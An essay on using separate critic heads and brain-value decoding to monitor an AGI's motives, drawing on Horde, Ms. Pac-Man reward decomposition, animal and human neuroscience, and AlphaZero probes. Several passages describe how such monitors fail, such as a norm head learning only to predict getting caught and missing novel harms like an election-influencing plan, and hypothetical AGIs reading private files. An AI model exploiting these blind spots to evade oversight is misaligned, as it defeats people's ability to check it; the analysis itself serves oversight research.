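Researchers have built critics with far more than three heads. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) gave a wheeled robot a large collection of small learners called demons, each of which learned to answer one question about the future. The programmer defined each question by specifying what to add up, when to stop, what final amount to include, and what behavior to assume from the robot in the meantime.

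To predict a collision, for example, one demon estimated how many time steps the robot could drive forward before its front sensor detected a nearby obstacle, adding 1 for each step. Another predicted how long a spinning robot would take to stop. It learned this on carpet, then adjusted when the experimenters suspended the robot in the air, and again when they put it on a wooden floor.

In another experiment, the robot spun at random while eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading. After 100,000 time steps, the experimenters let each demon control the robot in turn, and all eight did nearly as well as possible. Learning one skill took about 25,000 steps when the demon controlled the robot throughout, so learning eight took only four times as long. The software could run thousands of demons in real time on laptop computers. White, Modayil and Sutton note in *Scaling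 Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) that their group had already shown that thousands of such predictions could be accurate on a moving robot, but only for one way of behaving at a time.

These results suggest that limited computing power need not prevent programmers from adding many heads just for monitoring. Sutton and colleagues also stress that a value function has a definite right answer, which is the total that actually follows. An observer could therefore check a norm head by counting the breaches that follow its predictions, without understanding the agent's concepts. But the robot had sensors for everything its demons predicted. There is no sensor for a breach of norms, so someone would have to recognise the breaches before a head could learn to predict them.

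### The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

The demons mostly made predictions, but a critic's heads must also guide behaviour together. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze for points and avoids four ghosts. They gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own head. For each possible move, the program estimated how readily Ms. Pac-Man would reach each object, multiplied this by the object's reward, added the results and chose the move with the highest total.

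The program averaged 25,304 points from the game's usual start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. From varied starting positions it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 and 2,251. The researchers gave it the position of every object and other knowledge of the game, so the comparison with earlier programs isn't quite fair. But a standard learning program that received the same object positions scored 2,423.

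Choosing the weights was harder. An early version used 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. Its score rose to about 10,000 points and then fell, because when only a few pellets remained, the ghosts outweighed them and the program couldn't finish the level. For example, if the estimates are 0.5 for the last pellet and 0.02 for a distant ghost, the pellet contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the ghost contributes −1,000 × 0.02 = −20. The total is −15, so moving towards the pellet looks like a mistake. To fix this, the researchers rescaled the combined score of everything worth eating to lie between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost weight to −10.

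An AGI with a high norm weight could have the same problem. If every plan carried a slight risk of breaking a norm, and so got a norm prediction of −0.05, a weight of 6 would take 0.3 off every score. The AGI would still pursue exciting plans but would drop many useful, dull ones.

In a final experiment, the researchers added a head that recorded any sequence of moves that had completed a level without losing a life. When the same level came up again, this head gave the recorded moves such a high value that the program had to repeat them. The program reached 999,990 points, the most the game can display. An observer could have seen which head was responsible for each move, but the size of that head's output did not predict how many points the program would score.

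### Why heads must predict the same behaviour

Whether the heads' predictions add up correctly depends on what they assume about the agent's later behaviour. Researchers call an agent's way of choosing actions its policy, written π. If every head predicts its reward under the same policy, then

V^π = E_π[Σγᵗ(r₁ + r₂ + …)] = V₁^π + V₂^π + …

where E_π is the average over the futures that π could produce. The equation follows from the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but this holds only if every head is averaging over the same futures.

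*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies agents made of several learners, each with its own reward. An arbitrator adds the learners' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The agent can learn the best overall behaviour if each learner uses Sarsa, which bases its estimates on the action the whole agent actually takes next. Q-learning instead bases each learner's estimates on whichever next action would be best for that learner's own reward, so the agent may settle on worse behaviour.

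Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0.75 in curiosity and 0.75 in approval, or it can walk to a fork. At the fork, the left path gives 1 point of curiosity and the right path gives 1 point of approval, and the agent can take only one of them. With γ = 1, the heads could give these values:

| Option | Curiosity | Approval | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
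| Fork, if each head assumes its favourite path | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fork, if both heads assume the left path | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If each head's prediction assumes the agent will take the path that earns the most of that head's reward, the agent goes to the fork and loses half a point. Either prediction could come true, but not both.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that made this mistake after being trained with the method that lets each head assume its own best action. The agent moved around a small grid containing treasure, gold and cliffs. When it was directly below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the game ended. The heads' predictions explained this behavior. Taking the treasure ended the game, so the agent could not collect gold afterward. After bumping into the wall, it could still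 go for either one, so the treasure head predicted the treasure and the gold head predicted gold from among the cliffs. The gold head ignored the cliffs because falling off them affected a different reward.

Their solution was to find the next action with the highest total across all the heads and train every head to predict what would follow from that action:

target for head c = r_c + γQ_c(next state, a⁺), where a⁺ maximises Q₁ + Q₂ + …

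Q_c is the value of an action for reward c. With enough experience of every action, an agent that stores its values in a table will provably learn both the best behaviour and the right value for each head. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the small grid, simple networks trained this way came very close to the correct values.

The values from Ms. Pac-Man's heads were all based on the assumption that she would move at random from then on. Van Seijen and colleagues found that choosing moves by these values worked surprisingly well in mazes. The values would be misleading as forecasts, though, because a ghost is much more dangerous to someone moving at random than to someone about to walk away from it.

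Another difficulty, which *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, is that a head that receives information about only part of the situation can't accurately predict what the whole agent will do, because the agent's choice may depend on information the head lacks. This is a drawback of limiting a head's inputs, as Byrnes thinks the brain may do for nausea. For example, a norm head that received no information about what interested the AGI might fail to predict a breach that the AGI would commit out of curiosity.

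### Using heads to explain a choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues also developed a way to shorten explanations, since an agent might have dozens of heads. They subtract the heads' values for one action from their values for another, then look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the earlier example, suppose the alternative is to do nothing, which scores 0 on every head. With equal weights, curiosity's 0.6 alone outweighs the 0.2 against the plan. With a norm weight of 4, the disadvantage grows to 0.8, so the explanation needs both curiosity and approval.

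They tested their method on Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. Besides rewards for landing and crashing, the game gives extra rewards to help the agent learn, such as points for getting closer to the landing pad. The trained agents landed safely, but their critic heads showed that these extra rewards determined almost every choice, while the rewards for landing or crashing had hardly any influence. This result is some of the better evidence for Byrnes's proposal, because watching the landings would not have revealed it.

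The heads also exposed a fault in the training software. Some heads predicted large positive totals for penalties, which can only be negative. The software had produced small positive values early in training, which grew as the agent learned from its own mistaken estimates. Anyone can spot this kind of error without knowing what the agent is thinking about.

It is less clear how much ordinary people learn from such displays. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent decide which of four areas to attack in a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its choice and then saw what it did. Some saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, some saw maps of the objects that most affected those estimates, some saw both and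 some saw neither. At the end, all the participants described how the agent made decisions.

People who saw both displays gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither, but people who saw only one display did not. The accuracy of people's predictions varied greatly between decisions and did not improve with practice. At three of the decisions, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed those who had it. Someone monitoring an AGI would care most about predicting what it will do next, and the study gives little reason to think the bars reliably help with that.

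The researchers also found a problem they called paranoia. The agent predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy and would never choose to hit a friend. It had learned by Sarsa while making occasional random moves, some of which hit friends. The researchers turned off the random moves after training, but the heads still predicted their consequences. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

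Later researchers have extended the method. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to add separate value estimates to a broad class of actor-critic systems, which are closer to Byrnes's design. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used toy problems and Atari games, and applies the method to a robot arm that grasps objects and a flying agent that has to land. The method is still in use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine it with other kinds of explanation, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes it among methods for explaining agents that manage wireless networks.

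But good performance doesn't show that the heads are accurate. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that an agent with the 2017 design learned a driving task about as well as an agent with a single reward. This result doesn't rule out the mistake Juozapaitis and colleagues found, because an agent whose heads assume different futures can still happen to choose good actions.

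### What the heads predict after a weight changes

Changing a weight creates a problem much like the war-game agent's paranoia. The AGI starts to behave differently, but its critic heads still predict the results of its old behaviour.

Suppose the plan in the first example is to visit an archive, and the norm head predicts −0.2 because the AGI usually reads private files when it gets there. With a norm weight of 6, the AGI would leave those files alone. The visit might then score 0.4 for curiosity, 0.5 for approval and 0 for norms, a total of 0.9. But the old predictions still give −0.1, so the AGI doesn't go. If it never goes, it gets no experience that would correct those predictions. An AGI that can plan ahead might avoid this by imagining itself in the archive and comparing the scores for reading the files and leaving them alone.

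The norm head can also predict too small a penalty, which is more dangerous. Suppose the AGI rarely reads the private files at first, so the norm head predicts only −0.02 for a visit to the archive. The programmer then triples the weight on curiosity, and the AGI starts reading the files every time. Until the norm head has learned from the new behaviour, it will still predict −0.02 for the visit as a whole. An observer who approved the plan based on that prediction would get a warning only when the AGI was already in the archive and about to open the files.

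If an agent has accurate values for its current policy and always picks the action with the highest value, its new policy will be at least as good as the old one, a standard result that Sutton and colleagues describe. Likewise, if reweighted heads are accurate, the AGI's new behaviour will be at least as good by the new weights as its old behaviour was, though it may not be the best possible. The observer shouldn't rely on the heads as forecasts until they have adjusted to the new behaviour.

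If Byrnes is right that the brain's critic predicts roughly the next correction from innate circuits, rather than all later rewards, the problem may be smaller in a brain-like AGI. A forecast of the next thirty seconds depends less on later choices than a forecast of the next year does. But the shorter forecast also gives the observer less warning of what a long plan will lead to.

### Evidence from dopamine neurons

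Beren Millidge and colleagues have proposed that brains use something like separate heads. In their model, called reward bases, an animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or water, and weights these values by its present needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Vᵢ is the learned value for one type of reward, and mᵢ is how much the animal currently needs it. This gives a simple account of the salt experiment. Suppose a rat has learned that the lever predicts 1 unit of salt. If salt's weight mᵢ is normally −5 but +5 when the body lacks sodium, the lever's value changes from −5 to +5 without any new learning. Byrnes's main explanation works in much the same way.

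The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to errors about some types of reward than others. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in existing recordings from one monkey. As predicted, some neurons responded more to cues for food and others to cues for drink. They treat this test as preliminary, and a small set of neurons from one animal is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

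Rachel Lee and colleagues (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2024) offer another explanation for the differences between dopamine neurons. They propose that each neuron reports a prediction error for one feature of the animal's situation, such as its position or something it has just seen. All the neurons learn from the same reward, but each error is based on a different feature's share of the predicted value. This would explain why dopamine neurons in mice respond differently to events during a task but much more similarly to the reward.

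Both models allow for many error signals instead of one. In the reward-bases model, the signals would show which need made a cue attractive, whereas in Lee and colleagues' model they would show which feature of the situation had changed the animal's expectations, much like the weights in a linear critic. Lee and colleagues' evidence therefore doesn't support Byrnes's idea of one value head per drive, although a brain could divide its values in both ways.

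### What a drive's score leaves out

Separate heads show which drive a plan appeals to, but not which concept makes it appealing. If the curiosity head gives a plan 0.6, the observer knows that the AGI expects to satisfy its curiosity, but not whether it is curious about a mathematical proof or about how to get past a lock. The observer also can't tell whether the AGI values helping or being praised if one reward covers both and they always occur together.

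The programmer can create narrower heads, and van Seijen and colleagues note that a reward can be divided in infinitely many ways. But each new head needs its own training signal, which may not measure what the head is named for. As with labels for honesty, a "norm-following" head trained only on the breaches supervisors catch will predict getting caught, so it would score a breach close to zero if nobody was likely to discover it.

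A single number also doesn't show how likely an outcome is or when it will happen. A norm prediction of −0.2 could mean that the AGI will certainly tell a small lie, or that there is a 1% chance of a disaster scored at −20. An observer might accept the lie but reject the risk of disaster. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses timing by explaining an action through the outcomes the agent expects at different points in the future. Training one head for minor breaches and another for disasters could do the same for probabilities, but the disaster head would have few or no real examples to learn from.

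A critic head can misjudge any unfamiliar plan because it wasn't trained on similar examples. Suppose an AGI invents a new way of influencing an election, and the plan activates none of the concepts that accompanied norm breaches in training. The norm head may give it a score near zero, the same score it gives to watering a plant. Raising the norm weight from 1 to 6 would not help, because six times a score near zero is still near zero. An AGI that searches through many plans is especially likely to choose one that its norm head has wrongly scored as harmless. A head used only for monitoring doesn't influence the search directly, but it could still miss the danger if it learned from the same examples.

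## Values decoded from animal brains before a choice

A programmer knows which number in the software is the critic's estimate and can print it at every step, but nobody knows in advance which neurons in a brain carry such an estimate. Neuroscientists have to find a pattern of activity that occurs with a known reward, then look for that pattern when the reward is absent. They have done this in rats, monkeys and people, for choices between a few familiar rewards. Some recordings show an animal's brain representing first one option and then the other before the animal chooses.

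### Rats at a junction

A rat that reaches a junction in a maze sometimes stops and looks one way, then the other. Psychologists have suspected since the 1930s that it is weighing up the two paths. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, looked for signs of this in the hippocampus. This region contains place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot, so a decoder can estimate where the rat is from which cells are firing. It can use Bayes' rule:

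P(place | spikes) ∝ P(spikes | place) × P(place)

A spike is a single firing of a neuron. Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second when the rat is on the left path and twice a second when it is on the right, and another cell does the reverse. In 50 milliseconds, the first cell should produce an average of 1 spike if the rat is on the left and 0.1 if it is on the right. If the first cell fires once and the second stays silent, this pattern is ten times as likely on the left path as on the right, assuming the cells fire randomly and independently. If both paths were equally likely beforehand, the decoder gives the left path a probability of 10/11, or 91%.

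Experimenters can learn each cell's firing rates while the rat runs through the maze, then apply the decoder while it stands at the junction. In Johnson and Redish's recordings, the decoded location swept ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other. It went ahead of the rat much more than behind, so the rats were probably not just remembering where they had been. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes the two mazes. Six rats learned a maze with four junctions in a row, where only one side had food in any session. Two rats learned a maze with a single junction, where a tone signaled which way to turn.

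Johnson notes that one earlier analysis tracked rats' real locations best with time windows of about a second, which would blur these sweeps. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that activity could alternate between two upcoming paths eight times a second. At that rate, the activity represents each path for about 125 milliseconds at a time, so a one-second average would mix four turns of each.

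According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation also didn't appear to directly control which path the rats took, although it grew stronger as they approached the junction. An observer who detected a rat representing the left path therefore couldn't conclude that it would go left.

Decoding an imagined place is also difficult because the rat's actual position no longer shows whether the decoder is right. Johnson instead checks whether the cells agree with one another. If the decoder puts the rat's thoughts on the left path, the cells that normally fire there should be active and the others mostly quiet. This check rules out confused patterns, though a clear memory of the wrong place would still pass. Passing is therefore some evidence that the rat has a definite place in mind, but it doesn't show whether the rat likes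 that place.

### Reward cells at the same junction

Redish's laboratory looked for the missing evaluation by running five more rats through the four-junction maze and recording from the ventral striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens. About a third of the cells of the main type there responded when food arrived. During the first ten laps of a session, these cells also fired more at the last junction, where a wrong turn meant the rat got no food. By laps 61 to 70, this extra firing had disappeared and the rats had stopped pausing at the junction, although the cells still responded to the food itself as strongly as before.

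Rats stand still both to eat and to hesitate, so the researchers checked whether the cells simply fired whenever a rat stopped. They kept only the cells that responded at one of the two feeders on the rewarded side, since the rats stopped at both, and the result held. They also trained a location decoder on half of the laps and tested it on the other half. When a rat paused at the junction for more than 2.5 seconds, the decoder gave the feeders a higher probability than just before or after the pause. The same thing happened on 413 occasions when a rat turned back from a mistake, and the probability was higher before the turn than after it.

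This signal looks like a critic scoring an outcome that the rat has only imagined. It disappears with practice, which fits the idea that a habit takes over, though the researchers did not test that by devaluing the food. Only one side gave food in each session, so the signal couldn't show how a rat compared two rewards. The hippocampal and striatal recordings also came from separate experiments, so nobody could check whether the reward cells fired just as the decoded location moved along the path with the food.

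When reward signals appear depends on which brain region is recorded. Stott and Redish (2014), in *A functional difference in information processing between orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum*, gave rats a choice between rewards that differed in size and delay. The ventral striatum carried information about the reward before the rat decided, while the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eyes, did so only afterwards. *The Road Not Taken* (2012) also found that reward activity in rats' orbitofrontal cortex rose after the rat had turned towards its choice. That activity reflected reward in general and did not distinguish banana from fruit flavour. An observer recording from this region would get the signal before the rat reached its food, but after it had chosen.

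### Two pictures and a monkey

In monkeys, the orbitofrontal cortex seems to take part in deliberation. Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, taught two monkeys to associate pictures with rewards of four different sizes. On some trials the monkey saw a single picture, and on others it chose between two. The researchers used the single-picture trials to train a decoder to recognise the activity that went with each of the four values; chance accuracy was 25%. They then applied the decoder from moment to moment while the monkeys were choosing.

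The activity alternated between the patterns for the two pictures' values. The values not on offer provided a baseline, since a decoder picking up only noise should output them about as often as the values on offer. How the activity alternated also predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver. So Rich and Wallis could follow an evaluation during a single choice, whereas the striatal study had relied on averages over many laps.

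Their decoder identified only a value, however, and the experimenters had to work out which picture it belonged to from the options they had offered. If the monkey was choosing between a picture worth 1 and a picture worth 4, they could conclude from a reading of 4 that it was considering the second. They could not have told which picture it was considering if both had been worth 4. Someone watching an AGI would often have no such list of options, and would need a second decoder to find out what the value belonged to.

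Decoders can also predict a choice without reading any value. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021), activity in both regions predicted which way rats would turn when they were still on the stretch of track shared by both routes. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (2022) describes hippocampal activity that matched a rat's coming route before the rat left the start box. An observer could use these signals to anticipate an animal's choice, but not to learn what made one route more attractive than the other.

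### Calibrating a decoder on known rewards

The monkey experiment worked because the researchers had given each picture a fixed value. They could show the same picture many times, deliver its reward and collect enough examples to train the decoder. They could also use the monkeys' choices between pictures to check independently that the animals ranked the rewards as intended.

Even then, a decoder that learns from single options may misread a choice between two. Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, found that when monkeys chose freely, neurons there signalled each option's value relative to what else was on offer. This description fitted poorly when only one option could pay. A simplified formula shows what could go wrong:

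response = value of this option ÷ (1 + total value of everything on offer)

An option worth 4 produces a response of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 when it appears alone. Suppose a decoder has learned from such cases and the formula then applies to pairs:

| Other option | Response to the option worth 4 | Value the decoder would report |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 4 |
| worth 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| worth 4 | 0.44 | 0.8 |

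The option is worth 4 in every row. The decoder can still rank options offered at the same time, but the absolute values it gives are wrong.

A decoder meant to measure value can instead pick up something that usually rises and falls with it. A rat that expects more food tries harder, for example, so the decoder might be measuring effort. Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, separated the two by varying the reward size and the threat of punishment for an error. A threat makes a rat keener to respond correctly without making the food any better. Different groups of ventral striatal neurons tracked value and motivation, so a decoder trained only on reward size could have drawn on either group. The distinction between value and motivation is separate from the one between wanting and liking.

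Choice could also be mistaken for value, since animals mostly choose what they value more. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that different weighted combinations of the same neurons represented value and choice in macaques, so an observer could fit a separate decoder to each. Fitting both decoders requires training examples in which the animal sometimes picks the less valuable option.

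None of this can easily be repeated for an abstract aim. Suppose an observer wants to decode how much a woman values her country's independence. He can't deliver one unit of independence on some trials and four on others, or let her experience it hundreds of times. He could ask what she would give up for it, but then he would be training the decoder on her own account of her motives, which he wanted to use the decoder to check.

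The brain might make decoding easier by valuing everything on a common scale. Brain-imaging studies have found overlapping value signals for food, money, books and DVDs, so a decoder trained on snacks might also work for other goods. But the signals overlap at the level of whole brain regions, where separate groups of neurons could serve different goods, and the goods tested were all things a laboratory can hand out. Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues, in *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, showed that the orbitofrontal cortex also represents which food a person expects, even when the foods are equally valuable. A decoder trained on chocolate might therefore have learned to recognise chocolate rather than its value.

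A machine's critic already produces a number in units of reward, so an observer does not need to search for value among the neurons. But she still has no independently known quantity to check that number against.

### Decoding value in people

Human studies often calibrate their decoders with bids. In *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* (2023), activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex while people tasted food reflected how much they were willing to pay for it. Fatty foods slide more smoothly in the mouth and people bid more for them, so the decoder might have been detecting slipperiness. The researchers removed the part of each food's slipperiness that correlated with the bids and could still decode the remainder. The region therefore carried information about texture as well as value, which is a reason for caution about any value decoder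 tested on only a few kinds of food.

In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains reported in an auction how much various snacks were worth to them. Fast electrical activity rose with a snack's value at many sites, including some in the orbitofrontal cortex. At other sites in that region, the signal also depended on the value of earlier snacks. An observer recording from both kinds of site might therefore be able to correct for the influence of earlier snacks.

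Some decoding may pick up a passing mood more than a settled preference. *Lucky Rhythms in Orbitofrontal Cortex Bias Gambling Decisions in Humans* (2016) describes a card game in which players should bet high on an 8 or 10 and low on a 2 or 4. With a 6, both bets had the same expected reward. Rhythms in the orbitofrontal cortex were linked to a bias that changed from trial to trial and predicted the bet on a 6. Players bet high on 29% of those trials, so a decoder is useful only if it is more accurate than always guessing "low", which would have been right 71% of the time.

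The latest human work has shifted from decoding how much reward people expect to decoding which reward they expect. *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* (2026) taught people which cues predicted which of two odours, then decoded the odour they were expecting and related these expectations to their choices in a foraging game. Differences in how pleasant a person found the two odours did not explain the decoder's accuracy, so it was probably not just decoding value. For an observer trying to link a motive to an object, this may be more useful than another measure of value alone.

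### Changing the signal to see whether the choice changes

All of these results are correlations. If a decoded value only reflects a decision that another part of the brain has made, it could predict the choice perfectly even though changing it would not affect the choice.

Damaging or silencing a brain region tests whether an animal needs it. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two pictures one after the other and found many neurons that encoded the difference between their values when the second appeared. When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex with a drug, the monkeys took longer to choose, and they picked the worse option more often if the values were close. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), rats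 needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, which receives signals from it, to choose well. In recordings from six rats per region, activity related to the choice appeared first in the orbitofrontal cortex.

This evidence is hard to interpret because silencing a region removes everything it does. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2014) recounts that monkeys with orbitofrontal damage have trouble unlearning old reward values. Such a monkey might choose badly because its values are out of date, even if it compares them well. The case for the hippocampus is weaker still, because rats with hippocampal damage appear to respond normally to devalued food. At least in simple tasks, then, they can take account of an outcome without the sweeps that Johnson and Redish found.

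Raising a value artificially is a better test. Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* reports on work by Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues, who passed electric current through monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex during choices. A weak current increased the subjective value of individual offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in the predicted direction. A strong current disrupted the valuation and made choices more erratic. The predictable shift suggests that the choice depends on the value signal. The erratic choices are weaker evidence, since almost any disturbance might cause them. The weak current is also the closest thing in an animal to Herd's button, although it changed the value of an offer in front of the monkey and not the lasting value of a concept.

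Padoa-Schioppa thinks the same circuit underlies every choice based on preference, including whom to marry. That is a large step from monkeys choosing drinks, and researchers are still working out how the circuit makes even simple choices. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, re-examined mouse recordings that had suggested values compete in layer 5, one of the deeper layers of this cortex. They found that this conclusion did not depend on assuming that each neuron encodes only one quantity. But their evidence comes from the timing of activity, not from interfering with it. The alternation that Rich and Wallis decoded needs a causal test of its own, because Ballesta's current changed how much an offer was worth, not which offer the monkey was considering at a given moment. An experimenter could stimulate only when the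 decoder showed that a monkey was considering one picture, and see whether the monkey became more likely to choose it.

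## Planning programs and the value of imagined moves

The experimenters who recorded neurons in deliberating monkeys had to infer from the firing which picture a monkey was considering. With a chess program that plans ahead, an observer can read the imagined moves directly, because the software stores each one with its value. The best-known program of this kind is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

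### How AlphaZero scores a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and has two outputs. The value head, its critic, predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value of 0.6 corresponds to an expected score of 80%, counting a draw as half a win. The policy head, its actor, gives every legal move a probability.

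The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of imagined continuations with the current position at its root. Each simulation follows a line of moves down from the root until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, called a leaf. The value head scores the leaf, and the program adds that score to a running total for every move on the path. Each move's search value is the average:

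Q = (sum of the leaf values reached through the move) ÷ (number of simulations through the move)

What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the program reverses the sign for the opponent's moves. On the way down it always follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where P is the policy head's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have reached the position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy head likes and the search has neglected.

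Suppose the program can grab a pawn with its queen (P = 0.7) or make a quiet developing move (P = 0.3). Let c = 1, let N start at 1 for the first look at the root, and let Q be 0 for a move the search hasn't tried. All the values are from the program's side:

| Simulation | Move tried | Leaf value | Average for the capture | Average for the quiet move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | capture | +0.6 | +0.60 | none yet |
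| 2 | capture | −0.4 | +0.10 | none yet |
| 3 | quiet move | +0.3 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| 4 | quiet move | +0.2 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| 5 | capture | −0.5 | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| 6 | quiet move | +0.3 | −0.10 | +0.27 |
| 7 | quiet move | +0.2 | −0.10 | +0.25 |

The capture looks excellent until the second simulation reaches a reply that traps the queen. Before the third simulation, the capture scores 0.1 + 0.7 × √3 ÷ 3 = 0.50 and the quiet move scores 0.3 × √3 = 0.52, so the search switches. After seven simulations, it has tried the quiet move four times and the capture three times. In serious play, the program chooses the move it has tried most, so it plays the quiet move.

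An observer could read all of this before the program moves. She could see that the policy head gave the capture a high probability, that the value head's first estimate also favoured it, and which reply changed the result. The value head's +0.6 is a stored estimate, much like a cached value, while the average of −0.1 comes from looking ahead, and only the average would have helped her predict the move.

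The values of rejected moves are rougher than the value of the chosen one. The capture is worth about −0.45 after the trapping reply, but its average still includes the mistaken +0.6. Another 27 simulations at −0.45 would bring the average down to about −0.4, but the search is unlikely to run them on a move that already looks bad.

### Chess concepts in the value estimate

The tree shows which continuation the program prefers, but not what the value head has detected in the final position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside the chess network, which learned only by playing against itself. They had a great advantage over anyone searching an AGI for "human flourishing", because programmers have already written code that computes concepts such as king safety for any position. They took many concepts from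 the chess engine Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more themselves.

Each probe was fitted to predict one concept from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the network. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Probes for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position scored above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onwards, after the first 64,000 of a million training steps.

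They then turned the question round and tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here each c is a concept, each w is its fitted weight, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the sum to between −1 and +1. In the first version, the concepts were the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 steps, the weights had come close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

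Because of the squeezing, a piece doesn't always add the same amount to the value. If a pawn has a weight of 0.1 and the other pieces follow in proportion, an extra queen gives a value of tanh(0.9) = 0.72. A second extra queen raises it to tanh(1.8) = 0.95, adding only 0.23. The program therefore assigns much less value to another queen when it is already winning.

A second version used six broader Stockfish concepts. The balance of material began to predict the value at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces followed from about 32,000. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between versions of the program. He thought the version from 16,000 steps understood material only crudely, and that the version from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety better. His assessment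 supports the results because he based it on the moves rather than the network's activations.

However, McGrath and colleagues stress that their method shows correlation, not causation. The value head may respond to something that usually accompanies an extra rook. Editing the position can't always test this, because changing one chess concept can change another. For example, if a queen is blocking an attack on its king, moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check. The CoinRun researchers could at least test for causation by disconnecting a feature and counting the collisions.

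The probe's most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's assessment included 12 positions in which it favoured White too much, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's assessment can ignore such a capture because its search always looks further during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network takes the next move into account. Even a value estimate made without any search may therefore reflect likely next moves as well as the current position.

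### MuZero's hidden states and Dreamer's pictures

AlphaZero applies the rules of chess to work out each imagined position, so a person could set up any position in its search tree on a real board. Its successor MuZero works out imagined positions without the rules. It learns to turn what it observes into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and to predict the next hidden state from the current one and a move. Its search works much like AlphaZero's, but each imagined position is a hidden state.

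*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) sets out what the training minimises. The program imagines K steps ahead, and the loss is

Σ (policy error + value error + reward error), summed over steps 0 to K

No term in this sum compares a hidden state with a board or a picture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise says such a model can be right about values but wrong about what the agent would observe. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values for a certain set of policies, even if it gets everything else wrong.

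Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward only for delivering parcels, and one of its two routes would knock over a vase. If the vase has no effect on deliveries, MuZero's training does not push its imagined states to represent the vase. They might represent it by accident, but an observer couldn't rely on them to find out whether a plan would break the vase. The value wouldn't help either, because both routes would score the same.

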